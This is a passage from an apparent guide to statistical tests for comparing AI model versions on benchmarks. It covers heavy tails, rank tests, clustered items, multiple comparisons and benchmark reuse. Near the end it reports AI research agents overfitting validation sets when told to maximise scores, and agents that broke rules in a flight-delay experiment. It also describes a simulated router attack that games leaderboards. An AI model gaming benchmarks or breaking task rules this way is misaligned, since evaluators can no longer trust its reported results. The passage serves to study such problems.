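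Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that pairs people and multiplies the difference in their markers by the difference in their counts. Its false-alarm rate with heavy tails was between 1.2% and 1.5%. However, pairing halves the number of observations, and the test found 68% to 95% of the real associations, compared with 91% to 99% for the full-sample test. Liu and colleagues chose these settings after exploratory runs, so the figures show that problems can occur but don't measure how common they are.

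Pairing helps because it makes the observations symmetric when there is no association. The same applies to paired benchmark runs with exchangeable labels, however skewed the scores are.

Symmetry matters even more when the number of benchmarks *p* is a sizeable fraction of the number of runs *n*. Li, Pan and Zhou (2026), in *When is Hotelling's T² asymptotically F-distributed?*, study scores that are independent and identically distributed, or linear mixtures of such scores. For symmetric scores, the F distribution remains accurate in large samples if the variance is finite, and in some borderline cases where it is infinite. For skewed scores, they need the stricter condition that the probability of a value beyond *x* falls faster than *x* to the power −2.5.

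If this probability falls more slowly in one tail only, the approximation can fail completely. Li and colleagues prove that the error approaches its maximum of 1 for a Pareto distribution with an exponent between 2 and 2.5. T² is then systematically too large, so the false-alarm rate approaches 100%. But the ratio of bias to noise grows slowly. With an exponent of 2.25, it is proportional to the fourth root of *n*, so the problem might be small with 50 runs.

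Heavy tails can make some versions of T² unreliable even when the errors are symmetric. *Elliptical Regularized Hotelling Tests for High-Dimensional Change-Point Detection* (2026) uses a modified T² to look for a change in a series of vectors with 100 to 400 components. When the errors followed a *t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the version based on the ordinary covariance matrix raised far too many false alarms, while the false alarm rate of a version based on spatial signs stayed close to the nominal level.

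### Power with heavy tails

In Huang and Sen's simulation with 200 observations of two scores and infinite variance, T² detected the largest shift 10% of the time. Their optimal transport signed-rank test detected it 96% of the time, and the corresponding sign test 62%. On normal data, T² and the signed-rank test each detected the largest shift 95% of the time, and the sign test 36%.

Few measures have tails this heavy, and the advantage of rank tests shrinks quickly as the tails get lighter. For two benchmarks, Hallin and Paindaveine calculate the following efficiencies relative to T².

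| Student *t*, degrees of freedom | Sign test | Normal-score test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 15 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

There is less evidence for the 10 to 50 runs that most evaluators can afford. In simulations of clustered data, *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data* (2018) finds that T² had almost no power with 3 degrees of freedom, while spatial sign and rank tests still had good power. *A Relativity-Based Framework for Statistical Testing* (2025) compares T² with a simpler statistic that divides by the overall variance instead of inverting the covariance matrix. With 25 observations and 5 degrees of freedom, T² had a power of 57% and the simpler statistic 84%. T² would have needed 40 to 50 observations to match it. In a separate design with normal data, T² had a power of 41% and the simpler statistic 22%. Heavy tails may not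 explain the whole reversal, because the scores in the heavy-tailed design were also uncorrelated and had equal variances, so the simpler statistic lost nothing by ignoring correlations.

### Skewed differences and the signed-rank test

An update can leave the average unchanged and still break the symmetry that the signed-rank test assumes. For example, a new version may write slightly longer replies most of the time but get stuck in a loop less often. The differences in length would then have many small positive values and a few large negative ones, and the average length could stay the same.

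With enough data, the signed-rank test rejects whenever the probability that two randomly chosen differences have a positive sum is not 50%. For differences that follow an exponential distribution shifted to have mean zero, this probability is 41%. With 200 pairs, the test statistic averages about 2.3 standard deviations below its expected value under the null hypothesis, so the test rejects more than half the time. If the distribution is shifted to have median zero instead, the probability is 60%, and the test rejects about as often in the opposite direction. The signed-rank test is therefore a test of the mean or median only when the differences are symmetrically distributed.

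Huang and Sen simulated 100 observations of two skewed scores with mean zero. At a nominal 5% level, T² rejected 9% of the time, the optimal transport signed-rank test 27% and the sign test 45%. Huang and Sen count these rejections as correct because their null hypothesis is symmetry. For an evaluator who cares only about the mean, they are false alarms. Because the variance is finite, the rate for T² would fall towards 5% with more observations. The rates for the other two tests would tend to rise.

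The ordinary sign test avoids this problem, but it shows only whether replies get longer more often than they get shorter, not whether the total bill has changed.

### Equal centres and unequal spread

If two versions have the same centre but different spreads, the size of the rank-sum test depends on which version has more runs. The next table gives approximate sizes of nominal 5% tests when scores are normally distributed with equal means and one version's standard deviation is three times the other's.

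| Runs of the less variable version | Runs of the more variable version | Rank-sum test | Permuted difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 16% | 37% |
| 50 | 50 | 7% | 5% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1% | below 0.01% |

When the numbers of runs are very different, unequal spread affects the rank-sum test less than the permuted difference in means, but it still affects the rank-sum test when the numbers are equal. In the extreme case, where one version's scores barely vary, the rank-sum test's size is about 11% with equal numbers and approaches 26% as the less variable version's share of the runs grows.

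Studentising helps here, as it does for T². The Brunner-Munzel test, published in 2000, divides the rank statistic by a standard error that allows for different distributions. Its null hypothesis is that a random score from one version is equally likely to be higher or lower than a random score from the other.

For skewed measures, this hypothesis can be true even when the means are very different. Suppose the logarithm of reply length is normal with the same mean for both versions, but its standard deviation rises from 1.0 in the old version to 1.2 in the new one. A random reply from the new version is then longer than one from the old version exactly half the time, so neither rank test is designed to detect the change. But the average reply is 25% longer, so a customer who pays by the token pays 25% more.

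### Rare failures

Ranks limit the influence of every observation, including a complete failure. Suppose an old version of an agent scores about 80 on a task, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and never scores 0. The new version is the same except that it scores 0 in 2% of its runs. The mean falls by 1.6 points, but the chance that a random new run beats a random old one falls only from 50% to 49%.

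For 80% power at the 5% level, a rank-sum test would need about 13,000 runs of each version and a test of means about 540. An exact test on the number of complete failures would need only about 400. If the evaluator can define a catastrophe beforehand, counting catastrophes is more efficient than either test and also shows what went wrong.

None of these methods can detect a failure that does not occur in the sample. If one run in a thousand ends in disaster, a sample of 50 runs will contain no disaster about 95% of the time.

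Extreme scores can also make a version look better than it is. In the flight-delay experiment, a test of means would partly reward the agents that broke the rules. A rank test would limit this effect but still count the rule-breaking runs in those agents' favour. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka instead read the flagged programs and excluded the runs that broke the rules, whatever their scores.

### Transforming, trimming and robust covariance

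Taking logarithms is the simplest remedy for skewed, positive measures. If a new version multiplies every reply length by 1.2, the spread of the lengths also grows by 20%, but on the log scale the update is a pure location shift. T² can then work well on the logs.

Taking logs does not always remove heavy tails. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* reports that a normal distribution for the log of reply length passed a goodness-of-fit test for only 60% of prompts, while a *t* distribution with 3.5 degrees of freedom passed for 91%. The true percentages may be lower, because such tests reject too rarely when the distribution is fitted to the same data. With tails this heavy, a normal-score rank test would be more efficient than a *t*-test even on the logs.

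A log transformation also changes what is being compared, as Liu and colleagues point out for their disease counts. The mean of the logs describes the typical ratio between versions, so it does not change in the example with a 25% higher bill. The signed-rank test, unlike the rank-sum test, can give a different result on logs because taking logs can change the order of the paired differences.

Trimming keeps the original units. A 10% trimmed mean leaves out the highest tenth and the lowest tenth of the differences. To estimate its standard error, the evaluator replaces the trimmed values with the nearest remaining ones, calculates the standard deviation, and divides it by 0.8√*n*. One looping run among 20 has little effect on the trimmed mean. But if 2% of runs fail completely, it usually leaves out all the failures. The evaluator must choose the percentage before seeing the results and apply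 it to both versions. Removing only the new version's suspicious runs would bias the comparison.

Like T², robust covariance methods account for correlations. *Elliptical Regularized Hotelling Testing for High Dimensional Data* (2026) estimates the centre with a spatial median and the covariance structure from spatial signs. It then adds a constant to the diagonal of the matrix so that it can be inverted even when there are more variables than observations. In simulations with 100 observations of 200 variables, this test was usually more powerful on heavy-tailed data than the version with the ordinary covariance matrix. On normal data, the ordinary version was slightly better in some settings.

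With few observations, the choice of covariance estimate can matter as much as the choice of test. Hallin and Paindaveine analyse differences in eye measurements between ten fathers and their sons. T² gives a p-value of 0.18. Their normal-score rank test gives 0.24 with the ordinary covariance matrix and 0.33 with Tyler's robust one. None of these is significant, but changing the covariance matrix in the rank test raises the p-value more than switching from T² to the rank test with the ordinary matrix.

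## Dependence between items, runs and benchmarks

The sign test treats items as independent, each with a positive or negative score change, so it does not depend on the shape of the score distribution. But if ten questions refer to the same passage and the new version misreads it, several of the score changes will have the same sign. Tests of means also need independent observations, so such dependence raises the false-alarm rate of both kinds of test, usually by similar amounts.

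Some correlation in benchmark data is harmless or even useful. T² and multivariate ranks are designed to handle correlation between the scores within one observation, such as strict and loose compliance for the same reply. Correlation between two versions' scores on the same item makes paired comparisons more precise. In Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, pairing lowered the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 to 1.3 percentage points, the same gain as adding about 50% more questions. Correlation is harmful when it is between observations that the test treats as independent, such as questions on one passage, repeated answers to one question, or runs from the same day.

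### The design effect

Suppose *N* items come in clusters of *m*. Each item's difference between versions has variance σ², and any two differences in the same cluster have correlation ρ, the intraclass correlation. Differences in separate clusters are independent. Then

variance of the mean difference = (σ²/*N*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing *N* by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same precision.

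With 1,000 items in clusters of ten and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 and the effective sample size is 357. A test that assumes independence uses a standard error that is too small by a factor of √2.8, or 1.67. Its threshold of 1.96 standard errors is therefore only 1.17 correct standard errors, and a nominal 5% test has a false alarm rate of about 24%. The earlier example of 120 losses and 90 gains on 1,000 items gave a p-value of 0.038, but with this amount of clustering the correct p-value would be 0.22.

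The false positive rate rises further as the profile includes more measures. If the true variance of every weighted total of the scores is 2.8 times what the T² test assumes, a nominal 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis about 42% of the time with three measures per item and 77% of the time with ten.

Even a tiny correlation matters in large clusters. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 860 per subject. If the intraclass correlation within subjects were only 0.01, the design effect would be about 9.6 and the effective sample size about 1,250.

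Repeated answers to the same question are especially strongly correlated. Cacioli estimated intraclass correlations of 0.74 to 0.96 for four small models that each answered 2,000 questions ten times. A model's 20,000 answers therefore estimate its average score only about as precisely as 2,100 to 2,600 independent answers would.

### Why distribution-free tests fail too

The guarantee of a distribution-free test normally holds only when observations are independent or exchangeable. In 1971, Joseph Gastwirth and Herman Rubin studied what happens when observations are dependent. *N = 1 Designs* (Toothaker, Banz and colleagues, 1983) reports their results for nominal 5% tests on a series whose neighbouring observations have a correlation of 0.4. The next table compares these results with sizes calculated for the example of 1,000 items, assuming normally distributed differences.

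| One-sample test | Series with correlation 0.4 | Clusters of ten with correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| *t*-test | 14% | 24% |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | 14% | 23% |
| Sign test | 11% | 18% |

Gastwirth and Rubin's figures match large-sample theory for one-sided tests on a normal series whose correlations decay geometrically. For two-sided tests, the same theory gives about 20%, 19% and 15%.

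The sign test does slightly better because the signs of two correlated values are less correlated than the values themselves. In the clustered example, the correlation falls from 0.20 to 0.13. With right-or-wrong answers, the differences are already just signs and zeros, so the sign test loses this advantage and has the same size as the *t*-test, about 24%.

Permutation does not correct for dependence between items if the evaluator flips each item's sign separately, because the reshuffled data sets then lack that dependence. A permuted T² on items has the same problem. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* describes a similar error in cross-validation, where researchers apply the signed-rank test to results from overlapping training sets and get too many false positives.

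Testing for dependence first is not a reliable safeguard either. Toothaker and colleagues simulated 40 measurements in four consecutive phases with equal means, a design similar to finishing all runs of one model version before starting the next. When neighbouring measurements had an average correlation of about 0.28, a preliminary test found no significant correlation in 934 of 1,000 data sets. In 63% of those 934, an analysis of variance then falsely indicated a difference between phases.

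### When a shared passage matters

If the model has not changed and answers every question in a separate call, its random errors are independent even when questions share a passage. This clustering therefore does not raise the false-alarm rate of a test used only to detect whether a provider has altered the model.

Dependence between questions on the same passage matters for claims about similar questions in general. An update may help on some passages and hurt on others, with no change on average. A benchmark with few passages can by chance include more of the passages the update helps, or more of those it hurts. Because questions on the same passage tend to move together, the benchmark can then show a change that doesn't hold in general. Comparing an unchanged model with itself would not reveal this problem, because the passage-by-passage differences appear only when the versions differ.

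Updates do seem to have such uneven effects. In Cacioli's data, reliable losses outnumbered reliable gains in physics after the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, but the reverse was true in economics, law and psychology. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, losses outnumbered gains in only one of the four subjects, law.

If the evaluator asks all questions about a passage in one conversation, an early misreading can affect later answers. Errors on those questions are then correlated, even when the model and the set of items are fixed.

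### A cluster-robust T-squared

The simplest repair is to make the cluster the unit of observation. Let *S*_c be the sum of the difference vectors in cluster *c*. In *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data*, Jaakko Nevalainen, Denis Larocque, Hannu Oja and Ilkka Pörsti give a statistic that, without weights, is

*Q*² = (Σ *S*_c)ᵀ (Σ *S*_c*S*_cᵀ)⁻¹ (Σ *S*_c).

The middle matrix contains the products of all pairs of differences within a cluster, so it accounts for their correlation without a model of how it arises. As the number of clusters grows, *Q*² approaches a chi-squared distribution with *p* degrees of freedom. The theory assumes independent clusters, the same distribution for all observations, and the same joint distribution for all pairs within clusters. It does not require normality.

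With clusters of equal size, this is essentially Hotelling's test on the cluster averages. The evaluator in the example therefore has 100 observations, not 1,000, and needs more clusters than there are scores in the profile. The chi-squared threshold is conservative when there are few clusters. With three measures and normally distributed cluster averages, a nominal 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis about 2.5% of the time with 14 clusters and 4% with 30. In that case, the ordinary T² test on the averages is exact if it uses the F distribution.

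A permutation form of the test flips the signs of all the differences in a cluster together. It is exact if flipping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, as it does when the version labels are exchangeable within each cluster. As with pairs of runs, the test needs at least six clusters to reach significance at the 5% level.

When clusters differ in size, weighting the items can increase the test's power. The best weight for an item is proportional to 1/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ], where *m* is now the size of that item's cluster. If ρ is 0.2, a question from a passage with 20 questions gets about a fifth of the weight of a stand-alone question. But if updates affect long and short passages differently, weighting also changes the average being tested.

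### Clustered rank tests

The same formula gives multivariate sign and rank tests. The evaluator replaces each difference vector with its spatial sign or spatial signed rank, sums these within each cluster and computes *Q*² as before.

For a single score, Jiang, He and colleagues (2017), in *Wilcoxon Rank-Based Tests for Clustered Data with R Package clusrank*, describe two main approaches. Bernard Rosner, Robert Glynn and Mei-Ling Ting Lee rank the absolute differences of all items together, add up the signed ranks within each cluster, and then flip whole clusters. Take three passages with two graded questions each:

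| Passage | Differences | Signed ranks | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8, +12 | +4, +6 | 10 |
| B | −1, +5 | −1, +3 | 2 |
| C | +3, −10 | +2, −5 | −3 |

The total is 9. Six of the eight ways to choose the signs of the three sums give a total at least that far from zero, so the p-value is 0.75. The ordinary signed-rank test, which treats the six questions as independent, gives 0.44. For larger samples, the evaluator divides the total by the square root of the sum of the squared cluster sums and compares the result with a normal distribution.

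Somnath Datta and Glen Satten instead pick one difference at random from each cluster, compute the signed-rank statistic, and average it over all possible picks. This gives every cluster equal weight, regardless of size. The test remains valid when cluster size is related to the change, for example when an update improves the reading of long passages, which have more questions. The Rosner test assumes that cluster size and the change are unrelated.

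Both groups also have rank-sum tests, which suit cases where the versions answered separate sets of passages. Rosner's first rank-sum test swaps labels only between clusters of the same size, so clusters whose size occurs in only one version contribute nothing to the result. Datta and Satten's test also allows clusters with answers from both versions, but not with exactly one answer from each. The signed-rank test is the right one for such data.

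In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, all these tests had sizes between 3.6% and 6.0% with 20 or 50 clusters per group, even when the correlation within clusters did not follow the pattern that Rosner's tests assume. Extra items may add little power when the items in a cluster are highly correlated. With 50 clusters and an intraclass correlation of 0.9, the signed-rank test detected a small shift 29% of the time, whether each cluster had two items or ten. With a correlation of 0.1, increasing the number of items from two to ten raised its power from 44% to 88%.

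The two approaches can give different results on real data. In a study of 224 eyes from 121 patients, the Rosner rank-sum test gave a p-value of 0.065 for an association between a gene variant and eye disease, while the Datta-Satten test gave 0.006. An evaluator should therefore choose between them before seeing the p-values.

| Method | Main assumption, besides independent clusters | Number of clusters |
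|---|---|---|
| Cluster-robust T² | Finite variances | More than the number of scores, and preferably 30 or more |
| Flipping whole clusters | Reversing a cluster's differences does not change their joint distribution | At least 6 |
| Rosner, Glynn and Lee | Exchangeable items within clusters, and cluster size unrelated to the change | 20 worked in simulations; exact version for fewer |
| Datta and Satten | The same distribution for each difference, but cluster size may be related to the change | 20 worked in simulations |
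| Multivariate signs and ranks | The same joint distribution for all pairs within clusters | 30 mostly worked; results at 14 were uneven |

The last row comes from *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data*, which simulated two-sample tests on three scores. Even with 30 clusters, the unweighted tests rejected the null hypothesis too rarely when each cluster belonged entirely to one group, and the weighted tests rejected it too often when the correlation was strong. *Accurate and efficient P-values for rank-based independence tests with clustered data* proposes a saddlepoint approximation meant to give more accurate p-values than the normal approximation.

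Clustering, like ties, makes the null distribution of a rank test depend on the data, even when the test uses optimal transport ranks. Rank tests are then exact only if the evaluator flips or reshuffles whole clusters. The same is true of a permuted T², so the reason to choose ranks is again their power on heavy-tailed scores.

### Mixed models

Mixed models represent the dependence explicitly by combining fixed effects, such as the difference between two versions, with random effects for questions or passages. The NIST report by Keller and colleagues uses a mixed model for right-or-wrong answers to analyze 22 AI models on three benchmarks. In this mixed model, the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty determine the probability of a correct answer.

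According to NIST, this approach gives estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower confidence intervals. However, it requires more assumptions, and the evaluator can check only some of them.

The statistical models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of AI models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Their answers to the same question were more consistent on the table task than on the fallacy task, but their success varied more between questions. An evaluator could therefore gain more from new questions on the table task and from repeated answers on the fallacy task.

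Mandujano Reyes uses a linear mixed model to compare several models. In a simulation with 250 clusters, the correct standard errors for a single model's average score were about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the ones that ignore clustering, in three settings with increasing correlation or cluster size. With the uncorrected errors, a nominal 5% test would reject a true null hypothesis about 16%, 22% and 35% of the time. Evan Miller had found ratios of up to 3 on real benchmarks for reading comprehension and multilingual mathematics.

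On the MMLU-Pro data, a mixed model with a random effect only for the subject gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two language models. Adding a random effect for each question lowered it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a paired test. Accounting for the shared questions raised the F statistic for any difference among the six language models from 2.90 to 4.45. Five of the 15 pairwise differences were significant before correction for multiple comparisons, and three were significant after it.

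However, this mixed model does not solve the clustering problem for comparisons between versions. Its subject effect is the same for every language model, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from another. Under the mixed model, the remaining differences are independent, even within a subject. To allow for an update that helps in some subjects and hurts in others, the evaluator needs to add a separate random effect for each combination of version and subject, but the variance of these effects is hard to estimate with only 14 subjects.

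Software can also miss clustering. In an early version of the simulation, the fitting program estimated the variance between weakly correlated clusters as zero, which reduced the mixed model to an ordinary one that assumes independence. Mandujano Reyes switched to a formula that computes the clustered standard error directly from the data.

### Benchmarks that share common factors

Demšar's design, which counts each benchmark as one observation, raises the same issue on a larger scale. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and one component explained 79% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance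 in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Two earlier studies covered in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

Part of this correlation exists because newer and larger models are better at almost everything. In a study that Zhu cites, removing the effect of model size lowered the average correlation on an older leaderboard from 0.64 to 0.48. In Zhu's own data, the first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share, and adjusting for release date lowered that figure by 14.9 percentage points.

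These correlations describe differences among many models, while the sign test concerns the changes between two versions. If an update raises general ability, all 20 scores on a suite may rise for that one reason. The shared rise is a real shift, so the alarm is correct, but it is close to a single finding, and an evaluator should not present it as 20 independent confirmations.

False alarms can arise when changes are also correlated within groups of benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within categories such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between categories. If a general factor accounts for the 0.68, the remaining correlation within a category is roughly (0.79 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.34. For 20 benchmarks in four categories of five, the design effect would be about 2.4 and the effective sample size about eight. A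 *t*-test at the nominal 5% level would then give a false alarm about 20% of the time when there is no real shift.

This calculation is rough because changes between versions may be less correlated than scores across models. Epoch AI also notes that the correlations are based on few observations and depend on the range of models tested. Zhu's evidence for separate skills is mixed. A standard rule for choosing the number of factors gave only one, but linear methods predicted the score on a left-out benchmark slightly better with three factors than with one.

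Flipping the signs of whole categories doesn't solve the problem in this example, because four categories allow only 16 sign patterns and the p-value can't fall below 0.125. An evaluator with item-level records can avoid the problem by testing each benchmark on its own items and correcting for the number of tests.

Errors that affect a whole suite at once do more damage. Suppose the evaluator runs each version once, and a server setting that day gives the errors in the 20 differences a correlation of ρ = 0.2. If the errors are normally distributed, the sign test raises a false alarm about 31% of the time, compared with 4.1% if they were independent. Adding benchmarks barely helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is five here.

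### Runs made close together in time

Repeated runs of the suite can share errors in the same way. A provider may change its server software, hardware or load balancing from day to day, and runs on the same day share the effect. Suppose an evaluator makes 50 runs of each version, ten a day, with the old version in one week and the new version in the next. If runs on the same day have a correlation of 0.2, a test that treats the 50 runs of each version as independent has a size of about 25%.

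The evaluator can use daily averages instead, which leaves five observations per version. There are 252 ways to assign the version labels to ten days, so the two-sided p-value can still be as low as 0.008. If all runs of the old version took place on one day and all runs of the new version on another, no analysis can separate the effect of the version from the effect of the day.

A mixed model with a random effect for each day is another option. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* recommends it for military equipment trials, where it lets analysts draw conclusions beyond the few days of testing. The model still needs enough days to estimate how much results vary between them.

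For a planned upgrade, it is better to run both versions every day. If the evaluator makes five runs of each version on each of ten days, the day effects cancel out. With a correlation of 0.2, a test that ignores the days has a size of only about 3%, because it includes variation between days that no longer affects the comparison. Shuffling the labels within each day restores the correct size and the lost power.

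The size of these effects in practice is uncertain. Average accuracy barely moved when Kübler and colleagues changed the serving software and hardware of an open model, but they did not test commercial APIs.

After a silent update, the old version is no longer available, so the evaluator needs an archive of runs spread over many days. If the archive holds 20 daily averages and one new daily average falls below all of them, the one-sided p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If two new daily averages both fall below all 20, the p-value is 1/231, or 0.004. These p-values are valid only if the days are exchangeable when the model has not changed, so a gradual drift in the provider's servers could cause a false alarm. Later comparisons with the same archive are also dependent, because an unusually high baseline makes every new version look worse.

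## Reuse of the same benchmarks across many versions

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one comparison that the evaluator planned in advance. Evaluators usually run the same suite on version after version, which causes three problems. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of comparisons. If evaluators compare every new version with the same stored runs, and those runs are unusual by chance, they can cause a series of false alarms. And if developers use the benchmark to choose or train their models, its scores overstate how well those models handle new tasks.

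### Many comparisons at 5%

An evaluator who makes 50 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate. With only four comparisons, it is already 19%, as *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* points out. Testing a single comparison repeatedly has a similar effect. If the evaluator collects answers in ten equal batches, tests after each batch and stops at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate is also about 19%.

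The Bonferroni correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, whatever the dependence between the comparisons. Holm's 1979 method gives the same guarantee with more power. The evaluator sorts the *m* p-values, compares the smallest with 5%/*m*, the next with 5%/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

For 50 comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.1%. A test that detects a certain shift 80% of the time at the 5% level detects it only 31% of the time at this threshold, and the evaluator needs about 2.2 times as many observations to get back to 80%. To reach such a low p-value, permutation tests need at least 11 pairs instead of 6, or 7 unpaired runs of each version instead of 4. Liu and colleagues showed that the chi-squared approximation for T² also has larger relative errors this far out in the tail.

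Often nobody knows how many versions there will be. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, study question-answering services whose operators keep replacing components and certify the error rate of each new configuration. If 100 independent certificates each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 99.4%. One of their solutions gives the *r*-th certificate a share of 6/(π²*r*²) of the total error budget. These shares never add up to more than 1, however many certificates are issued. With a total budget of 5%, the first certificate gets 3.0% and the tenth only 0.03%.

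An evaluator who can tolerate some false alarms may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Online methods do this for tests that arrive one at a time. In LOND, which Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari introduced in 2015, each test starts with a small threshold, which the evaluator multiplies by one plus the number of alarms so far. After four alarms, the next test's threshold is five times its initial value. If the p-values are independent, the false discovery rate stays at or below the chosen level. If nothing ever changes, every alarm is false, so controlling the false discovery rate also controls the family-wise error rate.

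Medical statisticians disagree about when to correct for multiple testing. *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* describes a dispute over whether to limit the chance of any false positive across a trial of several treatments or to treat it as several separate trials. Nguyen, Kästel and colleagues (2026) report in *The use of complex clinical trials* that the US Food and Drug Administration generally doesn't recommend a correction for different treatments of one disease, but does require one for several doses of the same drug. Successive versions of one model are arguably more like doses of the same drug than different treatments.

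### One baseline for every version

Suppose an evaluator compares each new version with the same archived runs of an old one. With *n*₀ baseline runs, *n*₁ runs of each new version and equal variances, the errors of any two comparisons have a correlation of

*n*₁ / (*n*₀ + *n*₁),

which is 0.5 for equal samples. Rank-sum statistics have almost the same correlation, so ranking the scores doesn't solve the problem.

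Sharing a baseline leaves the expected number of false alarms unchanged but makes them cluster. With 50 comparisons at the 5% level and normal errors, the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 92% to 62%, but the chance of ten or more rises from about 0.02% to 6%. An evaluator who sees ten alarms in a row should rerun the baseline before concluding that the provider's models have deteriorated.

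Bonferroni and Holm remain valid with a shared baseline but are stricter than necessary. Charles Dunnett's 1955 method uses the correlation between the comparisons to calculate a lower threshold. With 50 comparisons and a correlation of 0.5, it requires a difference of about 3.1 standard errors instead of 3.3. The reduction is even smaller in an example from *Designs for adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial*, where two treatments share some of their control patients. With a correlation of 0.317, the threshold is 2.228, compared with 2.241 for Bonferroni.

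A larger baseline helps more. With 200 baseline runs and 50 runs of each new version, the correlation drops to 0.2. However, old runs may no longer be comparable with new ones. Clinical researchers have the same concern about control patients who joined a trial before a new treatment was added. Nguyen and colleagues cite a review that found four guidelines mentioning such controls. Only one gave advice, which was to avoid using them because conditions may drift.

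When each version is compared with its predecessor, neighbouring comparisons have a correlation of −0.5, because a lucky score makes one version look better than the one before it and the next version look worse.

### When the benchmark shapes the model

Suppose a developer trains 20 candidates that are all exactly as good as the current version, scores them on a benchmark and releases the one with the highest score. If the errors are independent and have equal variance, the winner has about a 21% chance of showing a significant improvement over the current version in a one-sided test with a nominal size of 2.5%. A rank test has the same problem, because the winner's scores do rank higher. Shuffling the version labels doesn't help either, because the selection makes the old and new scores non-exchangeable.

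Rerunning the winner on the same items removes the part of its lead that came from lucky answers. Some of the remaining lead may come from items that happen to suit the winner, and detecting that requires new items.

In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and co-authors proposed a "reusable holdout" to limit this kind of overfitting. It compares results on the training data with results on a hidden test set, and reveals the test result, with added noise, only when the two clearly differ. That year Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt also proposed the Ladder, a leaderboard that publishes a new score only if it clearly beats the best one so far. The number of test items needed to answer *k* questions accurately grows with log *k* if all the questions are fixed in advance, but in the worst case it grows with √*k* if each question can depend on earlier answers.

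Evidence from practice has been more reassuring than this theory. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, summarise two earlier findings. When researchers collected fresh test images for well-known vision benchmarks, accuracy changed but the models' relative progress stayed largely the same. An analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions also found little severe overfitting. One possible reason, discussed in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), is that models trained on the same benchmark make very similar predictions, so there is less noise to overfit when selecting among them.

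Most of this evidence concerns single scores, and profiles may be easier to exploit. Allouah and Duchi took the published item scores of language models on four suites and split each task's items into a reused part and a held-out part. They simulated an attack with thousands of "routers", which send each question to one of two models at random. The simulated leaderboard either published a router's profile unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one, or published only new records for the overall score. The attacker combined the successful routers by majority vote into a final router, which is a false winner if it beats all the real models on the reused items but not on the held-out ones.

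| Suite | False winners with profile feedback | False winners with overall scores only |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61% |
| Average | 95% | 49% |

A profile allows many definitions of "best". A router that doesn't improve the overall score may still be the best under some weighting of the tasks, and publishing its profile reveals something about the hidden items. Allouah and Duchi prove that if users can choose any weighting, the number of items needed grows with log *k* when the number of benchmarks is fixed, and with √*k* once the number of benchmarks is a large enough multiple of log *k*. Their results show that an attack is possible, but not how often ordinary development causes the same damage. The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the other suites.

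Experiments with AI research agents suggest that overfitting to a validation set can depend on whether the developer is trying to maximise the score. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Claude develop models for eight machine-learning tasks. Under neutral instructions, a fresh agent could largely reproduce the results from the training data and a 32-token description, which leaves little room for quirks of the validation set. The researchers then gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score above all else. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result.

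Developers can also train directly on public test items. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) shows that small models trained this way can get high scores on HELM without becoming more capable in general.

In all these cases, a significant T² or rank statistic may still correctly show that scores on these items changed, but it no longer supports conclusions about other items. A customer who uses a private suite to monitor a provider mostly avoids this problem, because the provider can't select models on items it has never seen.

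### Limited feedback and fresh items

Revealing less about validation results can limit overfitting. In another experiment by Bertran and colleagues, agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw the full scores. With 5,000 validation items, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the number of possible sequences of answers is small enough to bound the error. With 95% confidence, the first published accuracy is within 2.4 percentage points of the true value and the seventh is within 4.7.

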